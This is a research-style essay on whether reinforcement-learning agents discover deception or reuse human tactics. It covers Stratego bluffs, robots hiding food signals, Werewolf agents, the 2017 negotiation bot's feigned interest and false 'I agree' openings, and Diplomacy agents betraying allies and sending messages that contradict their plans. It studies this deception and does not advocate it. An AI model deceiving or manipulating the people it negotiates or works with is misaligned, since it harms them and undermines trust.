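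Perolat and colleagues show three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people on an online platform. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, which ranks only 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game, DeepNash advanced its real 10, and the opponent apparently took this for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it. In the third, DeepNash moved a Scout up to the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were a Spy about to strike, and a few moves later this let DeepNash win a 5. The researchers say they use words like "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally describe the moves that way. They picked the games as illustrations and do not report how often DeepNash bluffed.

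DeepNash also developed several human habits by itself. Like strong human players, it seldom put bombs in its front row. It usually surrounded its flag with bombs but occasionally left it unprotected, which experts such as Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, consider sound because it keeps opponents guessing. If an agent trained without human games can develop human habits, resemblance to human play is weak evidence of copying. However, de Boer worked on the project and looked for weaknesses in successive versions, which the team used to improve the program, so human expertise did influence its design.

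*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The paper also argues that DeepNash was weaker than its results suggested. DeepNash had won 42 of 50 online games, but its opponents were far below the top level and didn't know they were facing a program. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it won 19 and lost 9.

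Ataraxos started from scratch and played about 163 million games against itself, for less than $8,000. Early in training, a penalty kept its moves close to those of a player who picks a random piece and then a random legal move for it. The researchers gradually relaxed this penalty. Relaxing it too quickly made the program's choices less varied and often made the program easy to exploit. Bluffs that follow a pattern are easy to exploit too, because opponents soon learn to see through them.

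Players who studied Ataraxos noticed that it used some bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider too risky. It often put its flag in a back corner, which people think is hard to defend, and it moved its pieces in ways that made their ranks hard to guess. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent so persistently that some people would consider it rude. In Barrage, a faster version of the game that requires more bluffing, Ataraxos beat three of the four top-ranked players.

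These are players' impressions, without counts of each kind of bluff, but they suggest that self-play produces tactics that only partly overlap with human ones. A winning bluff that experienced people avoid is therefore better evidence of discovery than bluffing in general. Negotiation researchers could also look for successful tactics that experienced people avoid, but they would have to consider whether the agent had merely amplified something rare in its human data, which isn't a concern with Ataraxos.

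### Robots that hid their food

Deception can also appear without anybody programming a game of bluff. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues in which small colonies of robots searched for food in an arena that also held identical-looking poison. The researchers evolved the robots' controllers, keeping and varying the more successful ones each generation. Colonies that could signal with light did significantly better.

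Floreano, Sara Mitri and colleagues later had robots compete for food. At first the robots lit up at random. But successful robots gathered around the food, so the light was brightest there, and others learned to follow it. The food then became crowded, and over generations the robots came to give off less light near it, which hid its location from rivals.

The robots never went completely dark, though. As the light gave away less, other robots had less reason to follow it, so a robot gained less by dimming its own. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* finds similar incentives in a mathematical model of plants, where selection can favour hiding the signs of an attack from competing neighbours that are not close relatives.

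The robots withheld information, which is a milder form of deception than a false statement. Artificial evolution also differs from RL because it selects among whole controllers instead of reinforcing individual actions. But the robots had no exposure to human behaviour, and competition for food was enough to make them withhold information.

### Werewolf and inherited habits

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night. By day, all the players discuss who the werewolves might be and vote to eliminate a suspect, so the werewolves have to lie well. A language model can already produce plausible accusations and denials, but it also has habits from its training text that may not suit the game. On the first night, for example, the werewolves know nothing useful about the other players, and a model that tends to pick the same player number as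 its victim is easy to predict.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) uses RL to correct such habits. The language model proposes possible actions, including statements, and a separate policy trained with RL chooses among them. The researchers entered this agent in a tournament with four others. Each pairing played 100 games, with five copies of one agent as villagers and two copies of the other as werewolves. The new agent had the best results in both roles. Three of its rivals left every decision to a language model. The fourth also used RL, but could choose only from a fixed menu of actions, which can't cover everything a player might want to say. Its weaker results suggest that the freedom to compose new statements mattered as well as the training.

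*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) sorts free-form statements into a limited number of underlying strategies and optimises the choice between them. The language model then learns to speak in line with the optimised choices.

The Werewolf agents partly support the discovery view. Reward shifted them away from choices that human text had made likely and towards choices that won, much as it would in a game without language. But a language model composed every lie they told, and the win rates don't show whether RL produced any new kind of lie. A defender of the reuse view could argue that the policy was only selecting from human material.

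### Why talk is different

The best evidence for discovery comes from bets and piece movements rather than sentences. A bet changes what both players stand to win or lose, so the opponent has to respond to it, even if only by folding. Players can ignore a sentence when it is what economists call "cheap talk", a message that doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked.

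Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how conflicting interests reduce the value of such messages. Suppose a mechanic knows how much work a bicycle needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The customer wants to pay for exactly that much work, while the mechanic wants to do b more than that. If the customer believed precise reports, the mechanic would inflate them, so the customer can't trust them.

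Vaguer reports can survive. The mechanic might say "a little work" when the true amount is below some threshold x, and "a lot" when it is above. The customer would respond with the average for each range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For the mechanic to have no reason to mislead, the two responses must be equally far from what he would like when the true amount is exactly x:

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

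which gives x = ½ − 2b. If b is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 and the two phrases still tell the customer something. Once b reaches ¼, the threshold falls to zero, and the customer does best to ignore the mechanic completely. Haggling over a price is harsher still. A seller who wants more money whatever the bicycle is worth will always make the claim that raises the price most, so the claim carries no information.

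This is a serious problem for the discovery view. If listeners ignore everything said on a channel, lies earn no reward, so RL has no successful lies to reinforce. The theory predicts that selfish agents that start without a language will not learn to lie, because they will not develop messages that listeners have reason to believe.

### Negotiators that start without a language

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction. Two agents had to divide a pool of three kinds of item, and neither knew how much the other valued each kind. They took turns making proposals for up to ten rounds, and either could end the negotiation by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of rounds, neither got anything. The agents learned by RL alone, with no human dialogues. In some versions they could see each other's proposals, which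 were binding if accepted. In others they could exchange strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start.

Selfish agents learned to bargain through proposals, asking for a lot at first and then settling for less. The first agent's final reward was 0.24 lower than the value of its opening demand, and the second agent's was 0.18 lower, on a scale where 1 is everything the agent could have got. That resembles anchoring, although the researchers didn't test whether a high opening improved the final deal. In one negotiation that they print, an agent first asked for four of the item it valued least of the three, when the pool contained only one, and dropped that demand entirely in its next offer. This could be feigned interest, as it might be in a person, or equally an error left over from training. It is a single example, and the opening demand would have given both sides nothing if accepted.

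The symbols did not help selfish agents, which mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were worth. To see whether the messages contained any information, Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from them. It was right 21% of the time for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% for guessing without the messages. The agents achieved about 75% of the best possible joint reward with symbols and 77% without communication.

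The result changed when the researchers rewarded both agents for their combined score. These cooperative agents reached 99% of the best joint reward using symbols, and the guessing program recovered the second agent's values 81% of the time. The second agent had learned to tell the first what it wanted, and the first used that information. The learning method could therefore produce a working language, and conflicting interests probably prevented the selfish agents from developing one.

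*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports a similar failure in other experiments, where selfish agents repeatedly faced conflicts between private and common gain. Cao and colleagues suspect that their own agents failed partly because they couldn't remember earlier negotiations, and so couldn't punish a liar the next time. This explanation is unconfirmed, but people who bargain often do face that threat.

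Language models, which already share a language, behave very differently. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models requested shares of a limited supply, with and without talking first. In the most competitive condition, talking raised their joint efficiency from 18% to 63%. Without it, about four rounds in five failed because the two models had asked for more than existed. Both wanted to avoid that outcome, so their interests overlapped and this was an easier test than pure haggling. Even so, the models paid attention to non-binding messages, which Cao's selfish agents never learned to do.

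### Can lies come before trust?

The robots suggest one way deception could arise without a shared language. Successful robots gathered at the food, so their light happened to show where it was, and others came to rely on the light before any robot had a reason to hide it. Words could acquire meaning in a similar way if agents first cooperated and only later competed. A selfish agent that joined a group of cooperative speakers could then gain by deceiving its listeners.

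Cao and colleagues came close to running this experiment. In each community, they trained a central agent with ten others, some selfish and some cooperative. Selfish agents often collected nearly everything they wanted when playing against cooperative ones. But the symbols the agents exchanged came to carry information in only one community, the one with a cooperative central agent. The selfish agents evidently didn't need to lie, because their cooperative partners let them win.

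A trusting listener would make it much easier for an agent to discover deception through reward. For example, an agent that knows no English might have ten buttons, each of which sends an English sentence to a seller who believes what buyers say. One sentence falsely claims that another shop has the bicycle for $150. The agent could try all ten buttons, compare the prices it gets, and settle on the lie without ever having seen a person use it. It would have learned from reward what the lie is useful for, but the sentence itself and the seller's trust would still have come from people.

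Without the buttons, the sampling problem would be at its worst. An agent that had to find its lies by trial and error would practically never produce one that a seller could understand, because a ten-word sentence drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 words is one of 10³⁰ possibilities. Even actions without words can depend on conventions that human players share and *Diplomacy* agents trained from scratch have not learned. Agents that begin with English may also drift away from it when they train only against each other, which can make their lies unintelligible to the listeners they are meant to deceive.

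## The mixed view, and the 2017 negotiation agent that every side can cite

The mixed view is that RL on language models works much like the ten-button example, with people supplying the sentences and reward selecting among them. Imitation gives a model human habits at roughly human frequencies, whether or not they earn reward, and RL then makes the rewarded ones more common. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty combines the starting model and the reward in the same way.

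If this is right, agents trained on the same human data should use different tactics when they are rewarded differently. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that shows how this can happen. One part chooses a move, such as proposing $150. Another part finds a sentence from human negotiations that makes that kind of move and fills in the price. The researchers applied RL only to the first part, using three different rewards, and had the agent haggle over second-hand goods. When rewarded for a good price, it picked an offer and kept to it. When rewarded for long conversations, it put off making offers and, as a buyer, asked questions in 42.4% of its messages, compared with 30.2% for the other models. When rewarded for equal outcomes, it aimed for a price midway between the seller's listing and the buyer's target.

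The design partly guarantees this result, because the agent could only reuse people's sentences. A model that writes its own messages can change its wording and strategy together, which makes it harder to tell where each came from.

The mixed view could also become vague enough to fit almost any result, since nearly all results involve some human material and some reward. But it would be wrong if RL regularly taught models effective lies of a kind the starting model almost never told, or if very different rewards left a model's tactics unchanged.

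Much of the argument about where agents' tactics come from goes back to a small agent that Facebook researchers trained in 2017. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues taught neural networks to split a pile of books, hats and balls by chatting in English, and reported that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The agent is long out of date as a negotiator. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model trained with RL captured 84% of the available gains in the deals it made as a buyer, against 44% for GPT-5.4. But the 2017 experiment is small enough to examine in detail, and every side can find evidence in it.

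### The game

Two players see the same five to seven items and have to divide them. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10. If the players agree, each scores the value of the items they get. Both score zero if they record different versions of the deal or give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

The researchers chose the values so that every item was worth something to at least one player. These rules suit feigned interest very well, because any item that is worthless to one player is worth something to the other, so giving it up looks like a real concession.

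Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and 80% ended in a deal. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue and another 5 cents for a perfect score, so most probably had little reason to scheme.

### Imitation, reward and planning

The researchers first trained a network to imitate these dialogues. It read a player's items and values, then predicted the conversation word by word, including the partner's replies. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

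For the RL stage, one copy of this imitation model practised against another copy that stayed fixed, for 4,086 negotiations. After each one, training gave every word that the agent had written a credit of

γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score, μ is its running average score, T is the length of the dialogue, t is the position of the word and γ is 0.95. Words from better-than-average negotiations became more likely, and the last words gained most. If the agent scored 8 and its average was 5, the final word got a credit of 3, but a word 40 places earlier got only about 0.4. A feint comes early in a negotiation, so this method rewards it weakly. After every four RL updates, the researchers made one update on the human dialogues to keep the agent's language human.

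Some agents also planned ahead using a method called rollouts. Before each message, the agent generated 10 candidate messages and simulated the rest of the conversation 5 times for each, writing both sides itself. It then sent the candidate with the best average score. Suppose the two best candidates are accepting an offer worth 5 points and asking for the books. If the 5 simulations that follow asking for the books score 10, 8, 8, 6 and 0, their average is 6.4, so the agent asks for the books.

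Planning involves no further training, so an agent could feign interest because its simulated partner later concedes, even if RL had never rewarded that tactic.

### The worthless books

The best-known dialogue involved four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, which used both RL and planning, and the books and ball were worth nothing to it. The human partner valued each book at 1 point and each hat and the ball at 2 points.

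The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books that were worth no points to it. The person refused and said that the ball was "not going to give me anything", which was untrue. The agent then asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the person scored 6.

Lewis and colleagues read the opening as feigned interest in the books. That reading fits, but a player who always opens by asking for nearly everything would have written the same message. It is also unclear whether the feint helped. The person gave up hats worth 4 points and might have accepted the same split at once. The researchers report numerous similar cases but don't compare scores with and without a feint.

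### Scores against the imitator and against people

The agents did much better against the imitation model than against people. The table lists the agent's average score first and its partner's second, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Scores against the imitation model | Deals reached | Scores against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
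| RL | 7.1 and 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 and 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL and planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against people, RL lowered the agent's average score from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent with both RL and planning averaged 8.0 points to its partner's 7.1 when it got a deal, but more than two in five of its negotiations failed. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

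He and colleagues reran the RL stage without the updates on human dialogues and without planning. The resulting agent chose a demand, such as "i need the ball", and repeated it. People reached a deal with it only 33% of the time. Their explanation is that an imitation model often agrees after a few turns of insistence, whereas people get annoyed.

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that the imitation model agrees readily because nearly 80% of the dialogues in its training data end in a deal. They trained new agents on the same dialogues and tested each in about 100 conversations with people. An agent that was rewarded for its own score and practised with the usual imitation model failed to reach a deal 19.8% of the time. An agent with the same reward but a stubborn, RL-trained practice partner failed 9.7% of the time, and one that practised with the usual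 partner but was penalised for unequal scores failed 5.2% of the time.

Training on reward made the agent stubborn, since the model that only imitated people was not stubborn at all. But reward had this effect only because the practice partner had learned from people who usually reached a deal. This fits the mixed view well, because human data shaped both the agent's language and the partner it learned to exploit.

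### The evidence for discovery and for reuse

Supporters of the discovery view can quote the researchers. Lewis and colleagues write that the imitation model would probably give a deceptive message a low probability, because people in the data were generally honest, but that the message might earn a high reward. Facebook wrote in its announcement, *Deal or no deal*, that the bot had discovered feigned interest as a way to achieve its goals, and in the same passage described it as a tactic that "people use regularly". Quartz reported in 2017, in *Facebook built an AI system that learned to lie*, that Facebook wasn't sure whether the bot had learned the trick from the human hagglers or stumbled on it. Both explanations are compatible with the claim that nobody designed the deception, which only rules out a programmer writing the tactic in.

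Supporters of the reuse view can point out that the planner could choose only among messages generated by its model, which began as an imitation of people. If 1 in 1,000 of the model's messages feigned interest, such a message would appear among 10 candidates only about 1% of the time. The researchers also made unlikely words rarer by sampling in a way that squares the odds between any two words, so odds of 1 to 99 would become 1 to 9,801. If the planner often feigned interest, its model was probably already producing such messages fairly readily.

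RL itself also seems to have changed little. The researchers had each agent rank 2,083 human messages as possible replies and recorded the position of the one a person had actually sent. That position averaged 522 for the imitation model, 518 after RL, and 844 with planning. The best-known dialogue came from an agent that used both RL and planning, so RL may deserve less credit for the deception than it usually gets.

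When two imitation models negotiated with each other, 76% of their messages appeared word for word in the human dialogues. This is the reuse view's most striking figure but its weakest evidence, because an agent could feign interest using only sentences that honest people had written. Whether "I need the books" is a feint depends on the speaker's hidden values, and the wording is the same whether the books are worth 5 points to the speaker or nothing.

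A later experiment suggests that a model can raise its score without learning clever tactics. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 play the same game against itself in rounds of 500 negotiations, and after each round fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. In most of their experiments the model saw no examples of human play. Its average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. It had learned to follow the rules, stop inventing items and reach agreements more often, in 96.4% of self-play games, up from 6.8%. The researchers saw no sign that it had learned negotiation tactics. This is evidence against the idea that reward in this game reliably leads to deception, although GPT-3.5 had so much to gain from avoiding basic errors that tactics may have mattered little.

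### Saying "I agree" without agreeing

The agent with RL and planning also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating.

Lewis and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" often come at the end, and the partner rarely goes on haggling. A model that has learned this pattern will predict that its offer is more likely to succeed if it starts with "I agree", and its practice partner, trained on the same dialogues, may well stop haggling when it sees those words.

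If the explanation is correct, this tactic is a better example of the mixed view than the worthless books. The words came from people, who mostly used them sincerely. Reward and planning gave the words a new use, which depended on a regularity in how people talk. The tactic works on a partner that imitates this regularity, but people notice that no agreement has been reached.

### When both agents learn

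Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because updating both agents made them diverge from human language, an effect known as language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* as a slow loss of grammar and meaning in agents that start from human text and then train only to complete a task.

Words can drift from their usual meanings even when the sentences look normal. In a translation game, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) added a reward for sentences that a language model considered likely, which reduced the drift somewhat, but the words still didn't keep their meanings. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) explains that a speaker and a listener who learn together can settle on conventions that work only for that pair. Its proposed remedy resembles planning by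 rollouts, because a pretrained model suggests the sentences and reward only affects which one the agent picks. Agents trained this way drifted less and did best with human partners.

Language drift is a problem for the discovery view when the tactic is verbal, because a sentence like "I need the books" can mislead people only while it keeps its ordinary meaning. The agent could still have discovered the strategy of asking for something worthless and then conceding it.

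### The missing count

Lewis and colleagues remark that people were generally honest, but they do not report how often people feigned interest in the 5,808 dialogues, how often the imitation model did, or how much RL and planning changed the rate. The dataset is public, but no later study appears to have published the count. He, Chawla, Liao and their colleagues all used the game mainly to build better negotiators. Comparable figures exist for other games. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that deceptive moves made up fewer than 1.7% of the messages in twelve *Diplomacy* games whose players had labelled their own lies.

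Chawla and colleagues print a dialogue that hints at another possible origin for the tactic. In it, a model trained only by imitation values the single hat at 7 points and books at nothing. It proposes to keep the hat and one book, then gives up the hat and ends with two books and no points. This looks like a mistake. If the imitation model often asked for worthless items, reward could have turned that mistake into a tactic during RL and planning, even if no person had ever feigned interest.

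A program could do the counting, because the dataset records every player's private values. He and colleagues have already written a simple parser that works out from a message who would get which items. Feigned interest would be a demand for an item worth nothing to the speaker, followed by an offer to give it up for something else. Researchers could count this among people, then among all four of the 2017 agents, with each agent playing the same scenarios against the same partner.

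If people feigned interest in 5% of the negotiations where they could have, and the RL agent did so in 30%, RL would have amplified a human tactic. If people and the imitation model never feigned interest in 5,000 opportunities each, their true rates would probably be below 0.06%. Regular use by the RL agent would then be strong evidence of discovery. A much higher rate in the imitation model than among people would suggest that the model was blundering, especially if it often kept the worthless items.

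The count would not show whether the tactic fooled anyone. To test that, researchers could adapt a measure from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. The measure uses a language model to estimate what the listener believes after each message and compares that estimate with the truth. Here, the relevant belief would be about how much the agent values the books.

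### What each view predicts

Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that exchanged only numerical offers, without any human text. Some learned to get fairer splits through threats that would not have been rational to carry out. Reward also matters when the partner has learned from people. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), different reward signals produced versatile, competitive, stubborn and push-over negotiators in the same game with books, hats and balls.

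The three views make different predictions on four questions. In the third, "human partners" includes models that imitate people.

| Question | Reuse view | Discovery view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tactic appear without human data? | No, or only by rare chance | Yes, if the game rewards it | Yes in bets and offers, but not in language that people understand |
| Was it present before RL? | Yes, often enough for RL to find it | Not necessarily | The words and basic moves were, but the agent did not yet use them when they paid best |
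| Does it depend on human partners? | Not much, because the agent brings the tactic with it | No, any partner that it works on will do | Yes for talk, which needs a partner who understands and trusts human language |
| Does changing the data or the reward remove it? | Changing the data does, while changing the reward only makes it rarer | Changing the reward does, while changing the data does not | Either can weaken it, but other human data may supply a substitute if the reward stays the same |

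## Diplomacy agents trained with and without human games

Researchers can use the board game *Diplomacy* to test whether a tactic appears without human data and whether it depends on human partners. Meta, formerly Facebook, has trained agents with and without records of human games, and both kinds have played against people.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their written orders at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended location requires support, which often has to come from a neighbouring power. Promises of support are not binding. Only one player can win outright,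 so allies often have a reason to betray, or "stab", each other.

Researchers began with "no-press" *Diplomacy*, in which players cannot send messages. Players can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to suggest an alliance. If nobody wins, a player's share of the score depends on the square of the number of supply centres they hold. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

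### Learning from self-play alone

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned the no-press game entirely by playing against itself. One neural network suggests sets of orders for each player, and another estimates how well each player will do from the positions that follow. On every turn, DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among the suggested orders and trains both networks on the result.

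The sampling problem is severe in Diplomacy because a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders. In one game against a person, an early version of the agent left a French army where only two sets of Austrian orders could dislodge it. A random choice would have found one of them about once in a million tries, but the person found them quickly. The researchers then took orders that already looked good, randomly changed those of a few neighbouring units, and kept the change if it raised the expected score. Trying completely random orders helped much less. A learner can therefore find rare moves without a human example if it can reach them through small changes, just as a bargaining agent can adjust its opening price in small steps.

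DORA played 26 games of a two-player version of Diplomacy against five top players, including the one ranked first on the site webDiplomacy. It averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot imitates human games and plans one turn ahead. The "human-started" agent began by imitating human games and then improved through RL. The two DORA agents had the same training but different random starting points.

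| Lone agent | Its six opponents | Lone agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DipNet, which only imitates human games, was a weak player. Seven equal players would each score 14.3%, but DipNet scored 0.8% against six SearchBots and practically nothing against six DORAs. A lone DORA scored 22.8% against six DipNets but less than 14.3% against stronger opponents.

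### Why a strategy that beats its copies can fail among people

Suppose France and England can take Belgium if one moves in and the other supports the move. If both move, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody moves. They can agree that France always moves or that England always moves, and either convention works as long as both follow it. Copies of an agent that train together settle on one convention and lose nothing by choosing it over the other. If an agent then plays with others that follow the opposite convention, its joint attacks will fail, even when everyone is willing to cooperate.

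Bakhtin and colleagues attribute DORA's results to the difference between Diplomacy and two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In those two-player games, all equilibria are worth the same, so it doesn't matter which one an agent has learned. In Diplomacy it matters a great deal, because seven players need each other's support. The two DORAs had never seen a human game, yet each did badly among copies of the other, so the problem is more general than a lack of human experience. A strategy learned through self-play suits the players it was trained with and may not suit others, whether they are people or other agents.

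Starting from human games helps, but self-play can reduce the benefit. The agent that started from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. Throughout training, it drew its candidate orders from a fixed model that imitated human play. A version that could update these candidates scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates. The agents drifted away from human habits of play, which resembles the language drift in negotiation agents.

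### Reinforcement learning held near human play

To prevent this drift, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a planning method called piKL. For each player, it looks for the strategy π that maximises

expected score − λ · KL(π, τ)

where τ is a model that imitates human moves. This has the same form as the KL penalty on language models, with λ in the place of β.

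Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined this method with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Its planning algorithm models players as following human habits to different degrees, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.1, an expected gain of one percentage point makes a set of orders only about 1.1 times as likely, relative to its human frequency, while at 0.0001 the same gain would outweigh almost any habit. After the opening turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ set to 0.0001.

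Human data therefore restrained Diplodocus's own play less than the phrase "held near human play" suggests. The data probably served mainly to predict what the other players would do, on the current turn and in the rest of the game, which is different from supplying tactics. An agent may need human data to predict when a betrayal will succeed, even if it could have found the betrayal without them.

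The researchers compared two versions of Diplodocus with earlier agents and with BRBot, which used RL to find the best response to six agents that imitate people. Diplodocus-High was kept closer to human play during training than Diplodocus-Low. Four of the agents then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

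| Agent | Training | Average score against other agents | Average score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL | Imitation | 6% | Did not play |
| HedgeBot | Imitation, with planning during play | 14% | Did not play |
| DORA | RL without human games | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Imitation, then unrestrained RL | 15% | Did not play |
| BRBot | RL against imitators of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | RL with stronger ties to human play | 28% | 27% |
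| Diplodocus-Low | RL with weaker ties to human play | 29% | 26% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. DORA was an ordinary player among people, with a score close to one seventh, the average in a seven-player game. The scores against people have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA but not clearly better than BRBot. The scores against other agents probably overstate Diplodocus's strength, because five of the eight agents in that test population used the same planning method. SL was also an older program with a different network, which may explain part of its poor result. No agent trained only by imitation played in the tournament, so the results can't show how much RL added against people.

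### Betrayal without messages

Three expert players each reviewed 28 tournament games, seven for each of the four agents, without knowing which agent was which. Some of their comments are about agents betraying allies, and the scores don't show how often that happened.

One expert pointed to a game in which DORA, playing France, attacked Italy, its only ally. DORA had no human games to copy, so it must have learned to make such attacks from self-play. But the expert called this attack an egregious mistake, so it is a poor example of a discovered tactic. The same expert thought DORA didn't account for vindictiveness, and another noted that it attacked too many players without considering that they would turn against it. In self-play, DORA's opponents were copies of itself, which choose each turn's orders by expected value and may have taken revenge less often than people do. If so, self-play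 would have taught DORA that betrayal is less risky than it is among people.

BRBot had a different fault. One expert saw it signal to every neighbour that it wanted to work together while staying ready to stab them at any opportunity. He found the signals superficial and even "a little duplicitous". The other two experts mostly saw support orders that made no sense, so the apparent duplicity may have been clumsiness. But BRBot had trained against players that imitated people and never adapted, much like the 2017 negotiation agent's practice partner, so false offers of friendship could have kept working in training.

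Diplodocus-High sometimes spared a weak ally that it could easily have attacked, which one expert interpreted as discipline. Another said some of Diplodocus-Low's moves were stronger than a person would make and not what they would expect from one. Two of the experts rated Diplodocus-Low very highly, but the third called it very weak. Their comments and DORA's attack on Italy suggest that agents can learn betrayal as a move on the board from self-play, but need some knowledge of how people respond to judge when it will help them in games with people.

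### How CICERO decides what to say

CICERO added conversation to this kind of planning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes how Meta's team built it. The team had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in all.

The message writer started as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on text from the internet. The team then trained it to predict the next human message from the conversation so far, the state of the board and details such as the sender's rating. This training would normally produce a model that talks like an average player and has no particular plan, so the team added an input they call an intent, which consists of the moves that the sender and the recipient are expected to make.

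The human messages weren't labelled with intents, so the team trained another model to infer them. They couldn't use the players' later moves as labels, because some players had lied. They trained the labelling model only on cases where a classifier judged that the players had been truthful, then used it to label all the messages. If a player had promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally show the promised support. The message-writing model could then learn how to state the agent's actual plan, even from messages in which players had lied.

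During a game, CICERO produces a message in the following steps.

1. It predicts what each player is likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm weighs how good each move is against how likely people are to make it, and chooses CICERO's own move for the turn.
3. CICERO looks at moves that the recipient might plausibly make and picks the one that would help CICERO most.
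4. The message writer receives both players' moves and writes a message that fits them. If CICERO plans to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, for instance, it may ask for support into Bulgaria.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intended moves or are strategically poor.

CICERO replans every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it plays its latest plan, even if that contradicts its earlier messages.

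Only some of these parts learned from reward:

| Part of CICERO | How it learned |
|---|---|
| The wording of messages | Imitation of internet text and human *Diplomacy* messages |
| The labels that connect messages with moves | Supervised training on conversations judged truthful |
| The first estimate of what players will do | Imitation of human moves |
| The value of a position | RL in self-play, without conversation |
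| CICERO's move for the current turn | Planning with models trained by RL, with a penalty for straying from human play |
| Moves for later turns, used as input for messages | Imitation of human moves |

The message-writing model therefore never received a reward for winning. If a lie helped CICERO win, no update made that lie more likely in the next game. Reward could affect the words only indirectly, by changing which moves a message had to fit or which messages the filters removed. In the 2017 negotiation agent, by contrast, the RL stage adjusted the probability of every word.

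Meta entered CICERO anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Experts also rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% of CICERO's messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the board nor the intents. The other 7% of CICERO's messages contradicted its plan, so some of its false statements may have been errors with no strategic purpose.

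### Honest plans and human silences

The team's main way of keeping CICERO's messages honest was to give the model that wrote them the move CICERO intended to play. This works well for statements about the current turn, but it can't guarantee a full account. The model learned from people how to write a message while planning a given move, and people who plan an attack seldom announce it.

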